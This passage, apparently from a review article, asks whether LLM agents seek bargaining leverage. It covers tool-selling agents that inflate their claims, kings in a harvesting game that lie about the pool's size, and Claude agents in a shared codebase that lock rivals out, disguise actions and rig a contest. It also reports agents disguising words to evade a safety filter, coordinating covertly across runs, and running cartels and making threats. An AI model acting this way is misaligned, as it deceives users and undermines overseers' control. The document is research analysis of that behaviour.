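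Each seller saw a real output from its own tool, all the current descriptions, and how many times buyers had chosen each tool. It was told to get its tool chosen more often in the next round, and its instructions contained nothing about honesty or exaggeration. With all five seller models, the descriptions ended up listing more kinds of data than the vendors' originals, including some the tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this growth of claims toolflation.

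Sellers exaggerated only mildly with four of the models, and buyers succeeded about as often as before or more often. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of what a description promised was missing from the output its seller had seen. The sellers also copied one another until buyers could hardly tell the tools apart and mostly chose whichever came first in a shuffled list. Buyers' success on Amazon fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random.

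One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could answer none of the questions. Its history in one market with Gemini sellers shows how well exaggeration could pay:

| Round | What the description offered | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seller contacts | 0 |
| 4 | Product and seller data | 10 |
| 6 | Product data | 17 |
| 8 | Seller contacts | 0 |
| 12 | Product data | 40 |
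| 19 | Product data | 35 |

Winning choices this way doesn't change a seller's fallback, because it still gets nothing from buyers who choose another tool. It also can't improve its terms, because every tool costs the same and the buyer can only take it or leave it. The seller does gain share at its rivals' expense, which resembles a gain from leverage, but its position is closer to that of an expert that depends on a router to select it, except that the seller can rewrite what the buyer sees.

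The sellers have separate stakes and rewrite their descriptions to win a larger share, so they nearly meet the condition about purpose, but they don't meet the two conditions about fallbacks. The market also doesn't charge them for rewriting, and they start each round with no memory of earlier ones. A seller therefore has little chance to give something up now for a better position later.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar contest and does not advertise a product. Agents reported how confident they were, and a platform used the reports to allocate work or benefits among them. When the allocation depended strongly on the reports, agents systematically overstated their confidence. They exaggerated much less when the platform used scoring rules that rewarded accurate reports and they had help working out what each report would earn them.

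Checking sellers' claims would be more useful against these exaggerations than changing how a split depends on fallbacks, which would do nothing about them. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace show what each tool has returned beside its description. In shorter runs on Amazon, telling Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return also raised buyers' success from 41% to 94%, while telling them that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen lowered it to 30%. The same instructions had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol sellers, whose claims stayed modest throughout.

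Some sellers in such a market would have leverage if prices were negotiated and those sellers had customers elsewhere. A seller with plenty of other work could hold out for a higher price, and might take on unprofitable customers beforehand to gain that leverage. An experimenter could test for this by fixing the price in advance and checking whether the seller still took on those customers.

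## Agents harvesting a shared resource

A fish stock grows back if the people fishing it leave enough, whereas a token budget like the cluster's only shrinks. Economists call a stock that can regrow like this a common-pool resource. Each user gains by taking a little more today, but all of them lose later if they take too much in total. Research on how language-model agents handle this problem began with GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has versions about fishing, grazing and pollution. Most of the groups of agents they tested failed to sustain the resource.

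Newer models are less greedy individually. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight of them in a fishery built on GovSim. In at most about 1% of cases, a single agent caught more than the whole group could sustainably take. But together the agents still overfished in about a fifth of rounds when fish were plentiful and in more than half when fish were scarce.

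### A pool that doubles

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a simpler game called SovSim, in which four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Each copy can take up to $30 per round, in multiples of $3. Whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. Starting from a full pool, each copy can take $15 every round, because the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. If each takes $21 instead, they leave $36, which doubles to only $72, too little for each to take $21 in the next round.

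An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking another $3 adds 1 to the agent's payoff but lowers every agent's payoff, including its own, by 0.75. The agent gains 0.25 on net, and the other three lose 2.25 in total.

Over-harvesting would be evidence of leverage-seeking only if the agent could keep what it took and later use it to get better terms. In SovSim, the money an agent gains turns into payoff immediately and no negotiation follows, which limits how much we can learn about leverage from the game.

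When all four agents had equal power, ten of the eleven models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. With three of the models, the group earned exactly 920 in total, which is what four agents get by taking 15 each for eleven rounds and 30 each in the last. These agents therefore probably took the most in the last round, when a stockpile would have been useless.

Borah then made one agent more powerful. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the three "workers" took, but can't take more than 30. A "king" also moves last and may take everything the three "peasants" left. In a final version, the king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table counts models by how many of their five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

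| Version | All runs lasted | Some lasted | None lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Boss | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| King | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| King who announces the pool's size | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with letters for two models, one whose pools always collapsed under a king and one whose pools never did. Their behaviour hardly changed, so the models were probably not just acting out stories about greedy kings.

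### Threats, grabs and lies

Most kings took from the pool without trying to bargain. The basic version gave them no way to speak, so a king could threaten the peasants only through its actions, such as emptying the pool whenever they took too much. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's king took 72 of the 78 units that the peasants left in the first round, without waiting for them to take too much. This earned it 25.5, compared with 21 for leaving 60 in the pool, but it gave up eleven more rounds worth about 20 each. A king that wanted better terms from the peasants would have left enough in the pool for later rounds. In its written reasoning, the king compared payoffs within that round, although the same model answered every question correctly in a separate test of how much an agent could sustainably take.

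GPT-4o's kings came closer to bargaining. One took nothing in the first round to "signal my commitment to long-term sustainability" and encourage the peasants to hold back, which was an inducement rather than a threat. The pool lasted in all five of GPT-4o's runs. In the last round, the kings' average take jumped from about $20 to about $75.

The other agents often changed their behaviour under a king. In eight of the eleven models, peasants exceeded an equal share of the sustainable harvest more often than equal agents had. GPT-5's peasants did so in 64% of decisions, compared with 8% for its equal agents. Some of this increase comes from the measure, because the equal share shrinks with the pool. Llama's peasants cut their harvest from 15 each when the pool was full to 9 each when it held 30, but an equal share was then less than 4.

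Several copies of o3 playing peasants argued that the king would take whatever they left, so each peasant would earn only a third of what it took, or 10 for taking 30 and 5 for taking 15. These peasants were responding to a weaker position, but they took the money because they expected to get nothing otherwise, and there was no deal whose terms they could improve.

Gemini-3.1-Flash's peasants exceeded an equal share in every round, while its king did so in only one round in twelve, and the pool survived. Moving first can be an advantage against a king that wants the pool to last. If three peasants take 18 each, the king can take only 6 before the total passes 60. A peasant that understood this could use the king's restraint as leverage. But taking more also earns the peasant more money, so the size of its take doesn't show whether it wanted leverage or money.

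In SovSim, the kings' lies come closest to an action meant to change how the resource is divided. Across six models, kings misstated the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds, and most models usually understated it, which gave the peasants a reason to take less. Lying had no clear effect on how long the pool lasted, but the kings' average share of what the peasants left rose from 56% to 65%. Still, the king gives up nothing by lying, a lie changes only what the peasants believe, and the prompt had told the king that it could announce any amount.

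### A reserve that patient agents would have kept

A group can drain a resource without anyone having special power. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four agents manage electricity for users who produce a surplus by day and run short at night. After using its own supply, each needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a shared reserve, or 11 in total. The reserve holds up to 60 and refills each day by

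r × S × (1 − S/60)

where S is the amount in it and r is the refill rate. The reserve refills fastest when half full. With r = 0.733 it then gains 11 kWh a day, exactly what the agents need, and with r = 0.611 it gains 9.17.

The researchers measured how far the reserve fell below half full on average, allowing for wear that reduces its capacity. They compared the agents' behavior with the calculated behavior of users who care only about their own supply. Patient users value each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, and impatient users value it at 90%.

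| Fastest refill (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Patient users | Impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% | 0% | 35.6% |
| 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% | 0% | 58.2% |

They also calculated what a social planner would do, a single decision-maker who sets one policy for all four users to give the group the best service over time. The planner never let the reserve fall below half full in any of these conditions, so the agents could have avoided draining it. Even at the slowest refill rate, the group needed to give up only about 2 kWh a night of the 12 kWh of demand it could switch off.

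The patient users are a better comparison for the agents than the planner, which has no rivals. They compete for the same reserve and still preserve it, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the agents' failure. The agents behaved more like impatient users, though Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that poor planning, a limited understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but didn't help the other two models.

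Each agent also had a private battery. A full battery could only protect its owner against shortages. It gave the owner no bargaining leverage, because the agents couldn't talk, trade or see each other's requests.

### Restraint without strategy

An agent's restraint is as hard to interpret as its greed. In SovSim, taking 15 each is sensible for self-interested agents that look ahead, because the pool recovers fully from 60. Agents that split everything evenly out of habit would also take 15 each.

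Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found signs of such a habit in a related game. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability p that the players lose everything they kept. If they split the target equally, each player contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player ends with an average of 40 × (1 − p), so the group does better by contributing only if p is above one half.

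Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only reduce their payoff. Several could identify the better choice when asked separately, but their contributions hardly changed. When Huynh and colleagues paired a model with partners programmed so that any contribution would be wasted, no model took the profitable option of contributing nothing. Agents this insensitive to their partners may also overlook a chance to gain leverage over them.

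Selfish strategies can spread even if no agent adapts. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies as computer programs, some selfish and some meant to benefit the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up poorer. As with the favoured experts in a network, successful strategies were used more without having to work against their rivals.

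### Capacity that nobody used

In the two-service experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, four of the five models sent nearly all nine jobs to the service with six places, although rivals for a scarce resource should at least use all of it. An agent that switched to the idle service would have been certain of a place instead of having a six-in-nine chance, so staying was against its own interest.

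The same herding appeared with 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna. When a traffic report showed them each round's requests, all 16 first chose the larger service. The ten that didn't get a place all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups.

The cause seems to be that identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice. In the nine-agent version, the researchers added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. Groups running on GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent had a different number, compared with 5.12 when all nine had the same number. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the averages were 7.25 and 5.50. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts, grouped differently, and the overall share of requests to each service hardly changed. The agents' stakes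 and alternatives were also the same, so the improvement suggests that the agents had been failing to coordinate, not competing. The random numbers made little difference for Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, which kept crowding into the larger service.

### Savings followed by a vote

Rehm's fishery is closer to a test of leverage, because its five agents have accounts and make decisions together. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its account, and if the account runs out, the agent leaves the game for good. The agents can pass laws by majority vote. These laws are short programs that can limit catches, move resources between accounts and a shared treasury, or expel a member.

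If the agents can't agree on a new law, each falls back on its account and whatever it catches under the existing rules. An agent with 42 units in its account could go six rounds without catching anything, so it might hold out for a law that suited it. An agent with nothing could not survive even one round without a catch.

The voting rule makes this leverage easy to lose. Every agent has one vote regardless of its savings, so three poor agents can outvote a rich one, much as majorities did in Ali's voting experiment. They can also pass a law that moves the rich agent's savings into the treasury, so having those savings to fall back on gives it little leverage in a negotiation.

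Shared savings reduced conflict. In the harshest version, the lake can eventually supply only 28 units a round, 7 fewer than five agents need. Starting the treasury at 100 units gave the group enough to cover that gap for all 12 rounds, if it passed a law to distribute the units. The proportion of runs that reached the end without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and proposals to expel members almost disappeared. Extended reasoning produced the same 27.5%, but those groups survived by shrinking. Neither result shows whether private savings help an agent negotiate better terms.

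The agents voted in their own interest. Before each vote, a trial run showed what a proposed law would do, and agents sometimes discovered that the law they had proposed would expel them. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to support their own law when it would expel them than when it would expel another agent. With Qwen 3.5 122B, support fell from 85% to 3%. Rehm compared votes by whom a law would expel, not by how much each voter had saved.

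A few changes would turn this fishery into a test of whether agents save to gain leverage. The rules could protect private accounts from confiscation and make the agents negotiate shares of the remaining harvest after six rounds. As in the test with a fallback for sale, an arbitrator would impose Nash's split if the agents disagreed, and a second version would fix equal shares from the start. Here, the arbitrator would count each agent's savings towards its fallback. Savings would help the agents through lean rounds in both versions, so only the extra saving in the first would suggest that they wanted leverage. That extra saving would also visibly reduce the later stock, since fish that an agent takes early to build up its account can't reproduce.

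## Three Claude agents with incompatible orders in one codebase

The agents in Rehm's fishery could settle a dispute by passing a law. Anthropic tested agents that had no such procedure and did not know at first that they had rivals. Its Frontier Red Team published the experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* on 13 August 2026. Some of the newer models shut their rivals out of the system and only later agreed to a truce. This could be fallback-strengthening, since shutting out rivals leaves them with less if the talks fail.

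### Four hours on one server

Each run involved three copies of the same Claude model, each working on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held a Python program. The researchers told one agent to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. They watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model. *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* (Bai, 2026) lists six models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

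With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, stopped each other's programs and blocked each other's accounts. Some disguised what they were doing or made it look like another agent's work.

The researchers counted a run as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, either ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Bai puts the share that ended by force at about 60%. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

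Some of these truces weren't peaceful, although the news report *When AI Agents Clash* describes them that way. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by forcibly locking others out, the lock-out was then reversed, and the three agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces. It writes that Mythos models "often" lock others out before resolving a conflict productively, but gives no number. The 98% figure therefore measures how the conflicts ended and provides little information about how the agents behaved before then.

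### Did locking rivals out bring better terms?

Nash's rule gives an idea of what a lock-out should be worth. Only one version can replace the original program, so suppose the agents bargain over each one's chance of having its version chosen. If they keep fighting, each has a 20% chance of finishing its version, which leaves a 40% chance that nobody finishes. An agreement ensures that somebody does, so each agent gets its 20% plus a third of the remaining 40%. Now suppose instead that one agent has locked the others out and has a 90% chance of finishing alone.

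| | Chances if they don't agree | Chances under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody locked out | 20%, 20%, 20% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| First agent has locked out the others | 90%, 0%, 0% | 93%, 3%, 3% |

If lock-outs gave agents this much leverage and the agents used it, the agent that imposed the lock-out should nearly always have ended up with its own language in place. Anthropic does not report which agent prevailed in these runs.

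The order of events is some evidence against the idea that agents locked rivals out to gain leverage. An agent that wanted concessions would keep its rivals locked out until they agreed, but here the lock-out ended before the truce. Many truces also consisted of apologising, removing the hostile code and asking a person to step in. An agent that cared only about its task would have little reason to give up a successful lock-out, which gave it a 90% chance of finishing, for a truce that let a person decide the outcome.

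A lock-out could still influence the terms after it ended, because the other agents would know that their rival could do it again and might concede more. This would give the rival leverage even if it had locked them out only to protect its work.

Anthropic's researchers could look for such an effect in the runs they already have. If a lock-out makes no difference, the agent that imposed it should win about a third of the truces that produce a winner. They would have to compare agents assigned the same language, because a program in one language may be easier to finish or more likely to win a comparison. They would also need to check how much work each agent had done before the lock-out, because a faster agent might both lock out its rivals first and have the best program to show them.

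### A contest that suited Rust

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents bargained over terms. They proposed a performance contest between the languages, which they called a bake-off, with the losers giving way to the winner. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected to win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned against being seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

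The Rust agent was clearly seeking a better outcome from the agreement, and it tried to get one by influencing the rule for choosing a winner. Proposing a contest didn't change where any agent would be if the talks collapsed, but influencing the rule can be just as valuable as improving a fallback. A contest over how easily other programmers could read the code might have favoured a different language.

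It's less clear why the other two accepted. Suppose a speed contest gave Rust an 80% chance of winning and the others 10% each. The others would have done better to keep fighting, which gave them a 20% chance each according to the table. Perhaps they overestimated their chances in the contest, or expected to do even worse if the fight continued. They may also have thought that ending the damage mattered more than finishing their own task, in which case their fallback would be a poor guide to what they would accept.

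None of the three users had agreed to a contest between the agents. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the contest left two of them without the program they had asked for. It argues that people should decide in advance who may change a goal, stop the work or accept the result, and put those rules where the agents can't renegotiate them.

In the passages that Anthropic quotes, no agent describes a lock-out as a way to get a better deal or offers to restore a rival's access in return for a concession. A Mythos Preview agent considered taking away its rivals' access and called this "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues. It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the program unusable.

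That is only limited evidence that no agent had such a plan, because the quotations are a handful of passages from 720 runs and a model may not write down everything that affects its choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes stopped a task early for reasons that researchers could detect in its internal activity but it never mentioned. Searching all 720 runs for offers to lift a lock-out would be more informative, because an agent has to state such an offer for it to work.

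### Protecting the task

The agents may simply have been protecting their work. Each saw its changes disappear and its programs stop, and had an order to finish the job. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that as training becomes more aggressive, this kind of overeagerness could bring agents into conflict over small mistakes, even when they are supposed to be cooperating.

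This explanation fits the older models especially well. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider others' goals, and an agent that doesn't consider its rival's goals is unlikely to be planning to win concessions from it.

The Mythos models are harder to judge, because they did sometimes work out what their rivals wanted and make proposals that reflected it. Even so, the sequence of lock-out, reversal and truce could have happened without a bargaining plan. A lock-out stops the damage at once, and the agent may then realise that the others were following their own orders, restore their access and look for a solution. Anthropic also notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can take forceful action more quickly. A newer model might therefore lock out its rivals early because it can, before it understands who they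 are.

The timing of that realisation would help distinguish the two explanations. If an agent did not mention an agreement in its reasoning until after the lock-out, the lock-out was probably not preparation for one. If the agent was considering terms before the lock-out, leverage would be a more plausible motive.

The researchers could also make a simple change to the experiment and tell all three agents at the start what the others had been asked to do. The tasks would still be incompatible, but the agents would have no reason to mistake one another for saboteurs. If lock-outs became rare, misunderstanding would have caused most of the earlier ones. If they remained common, the agents might still be protecting their work, since another agent could overwrite it without meaning harm.

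To rule that out as well, each agent could work on a private copy that the others couldn't change. The three would then negotiate over whose copy to install on the shared server. If they disagreed, an arbitrator would draw lots, with odds that followed Nash's rule in the open version and were equal in the fixed version. A lock-out wouldn't protect anyone's work in either version, but in the open version it would raise the chance that the agent imposing it won the draw from 33% to 93%. An agent that imposed a lock-out only in the open version would be seeking leverage.

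In Anthropic's experiment, the agents met two of the four conditions for seeking leverage. Their stakes were separate, since at most one could complete its task, and each could worsen the others' fallbacks by spending time it could have used on its own program. Nobody has shown that the terms of the truces depended on those fallbacks, or that any agent imposed a lock-out to influence the terms.

### Comparable conflicts outside the experiment

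The researchers created the conflict by giving the agents incompatible tasks, and gave them enough control over the shared machine to shut each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that these two circumstances rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment shows how such a conflict can develop once it has begun, but the 98% and the other rates don't measure how often deployed agents fight or make peace. Withholding that level of control over the machine would prevent most lock-outs, whatever the agents' motives.

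All three agents in a run were also copies of one model. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave a code branch exactly the same name. Copies that make such similar choices may be unusually likely to accept each other's proposals, so a truce between agents from different companies could be harder to reach.

Sharing a codebase doesn't by itself make Claude agents fight. When the same researchers had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together, the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files. This left less room for conflict, but they also hardly worked together, and the games were bad.

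Anthropic writes that behaviour seen in real-world deployment inspired the codebase experiment, but gives no example. The closest documented case is in the Anthropic system card. Several Mythos 5 agents were supposed to solve mathematics problems independently, but a fault sometimes started them in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on requests to outside software. Many of them stopped the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being stopped themselves.

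Nobody had given these agents incompatible goals. Each could solve its problem without preventing the others from solving theirs, but they competed for requests, and stopping one agent would leave more requests for the rest. As with the cancelled jobs on the shared cluster, an agent could gain immediately without negotiating.

Some of the Mythos 5 agents also mistakenly thought a safety filter was stopping them because of particular words in their reasoning, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. Agents that believed they were dealing with an automatic filter would have seen nobody to bargain with. The system card reports no negotiation between the agents either, so this case fits self-protection much better than leverage-seeking.

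Anthropic says such conflicts are very rare and that it had observed only this one. It found the case by monitoring most of its internal traffic. That traffic included evaluations as well as ordinary work, so the case may not count as deployment.

The best-known recent incidents involving several agents involved cooperation. Anderson discusses three. OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents. Only the third was a deployment in the usual sense, since the other two began as evaluations. In the first two, agents that should have worked independently helped each other, which is nearly the opposite of competing for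 leverage.

These incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents with their own email accounts and storage, notes that there is little evidence about failures among agents that run continuously alongside people and other agents. Leverage-seeking would also be harder to notice than a cyberattack, because an agent that quietly improved its position before a negotiation might leave nothing to report.

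Training could make such behaviour more common. Anderson expects some agents to try to gain power over others if developers train them to compete. His example is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of rival vending-machine businesses in which Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened their rivals. A threat is a more direct attempt to gain leverage than a lock-out, because it works only if the other side gives way. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.
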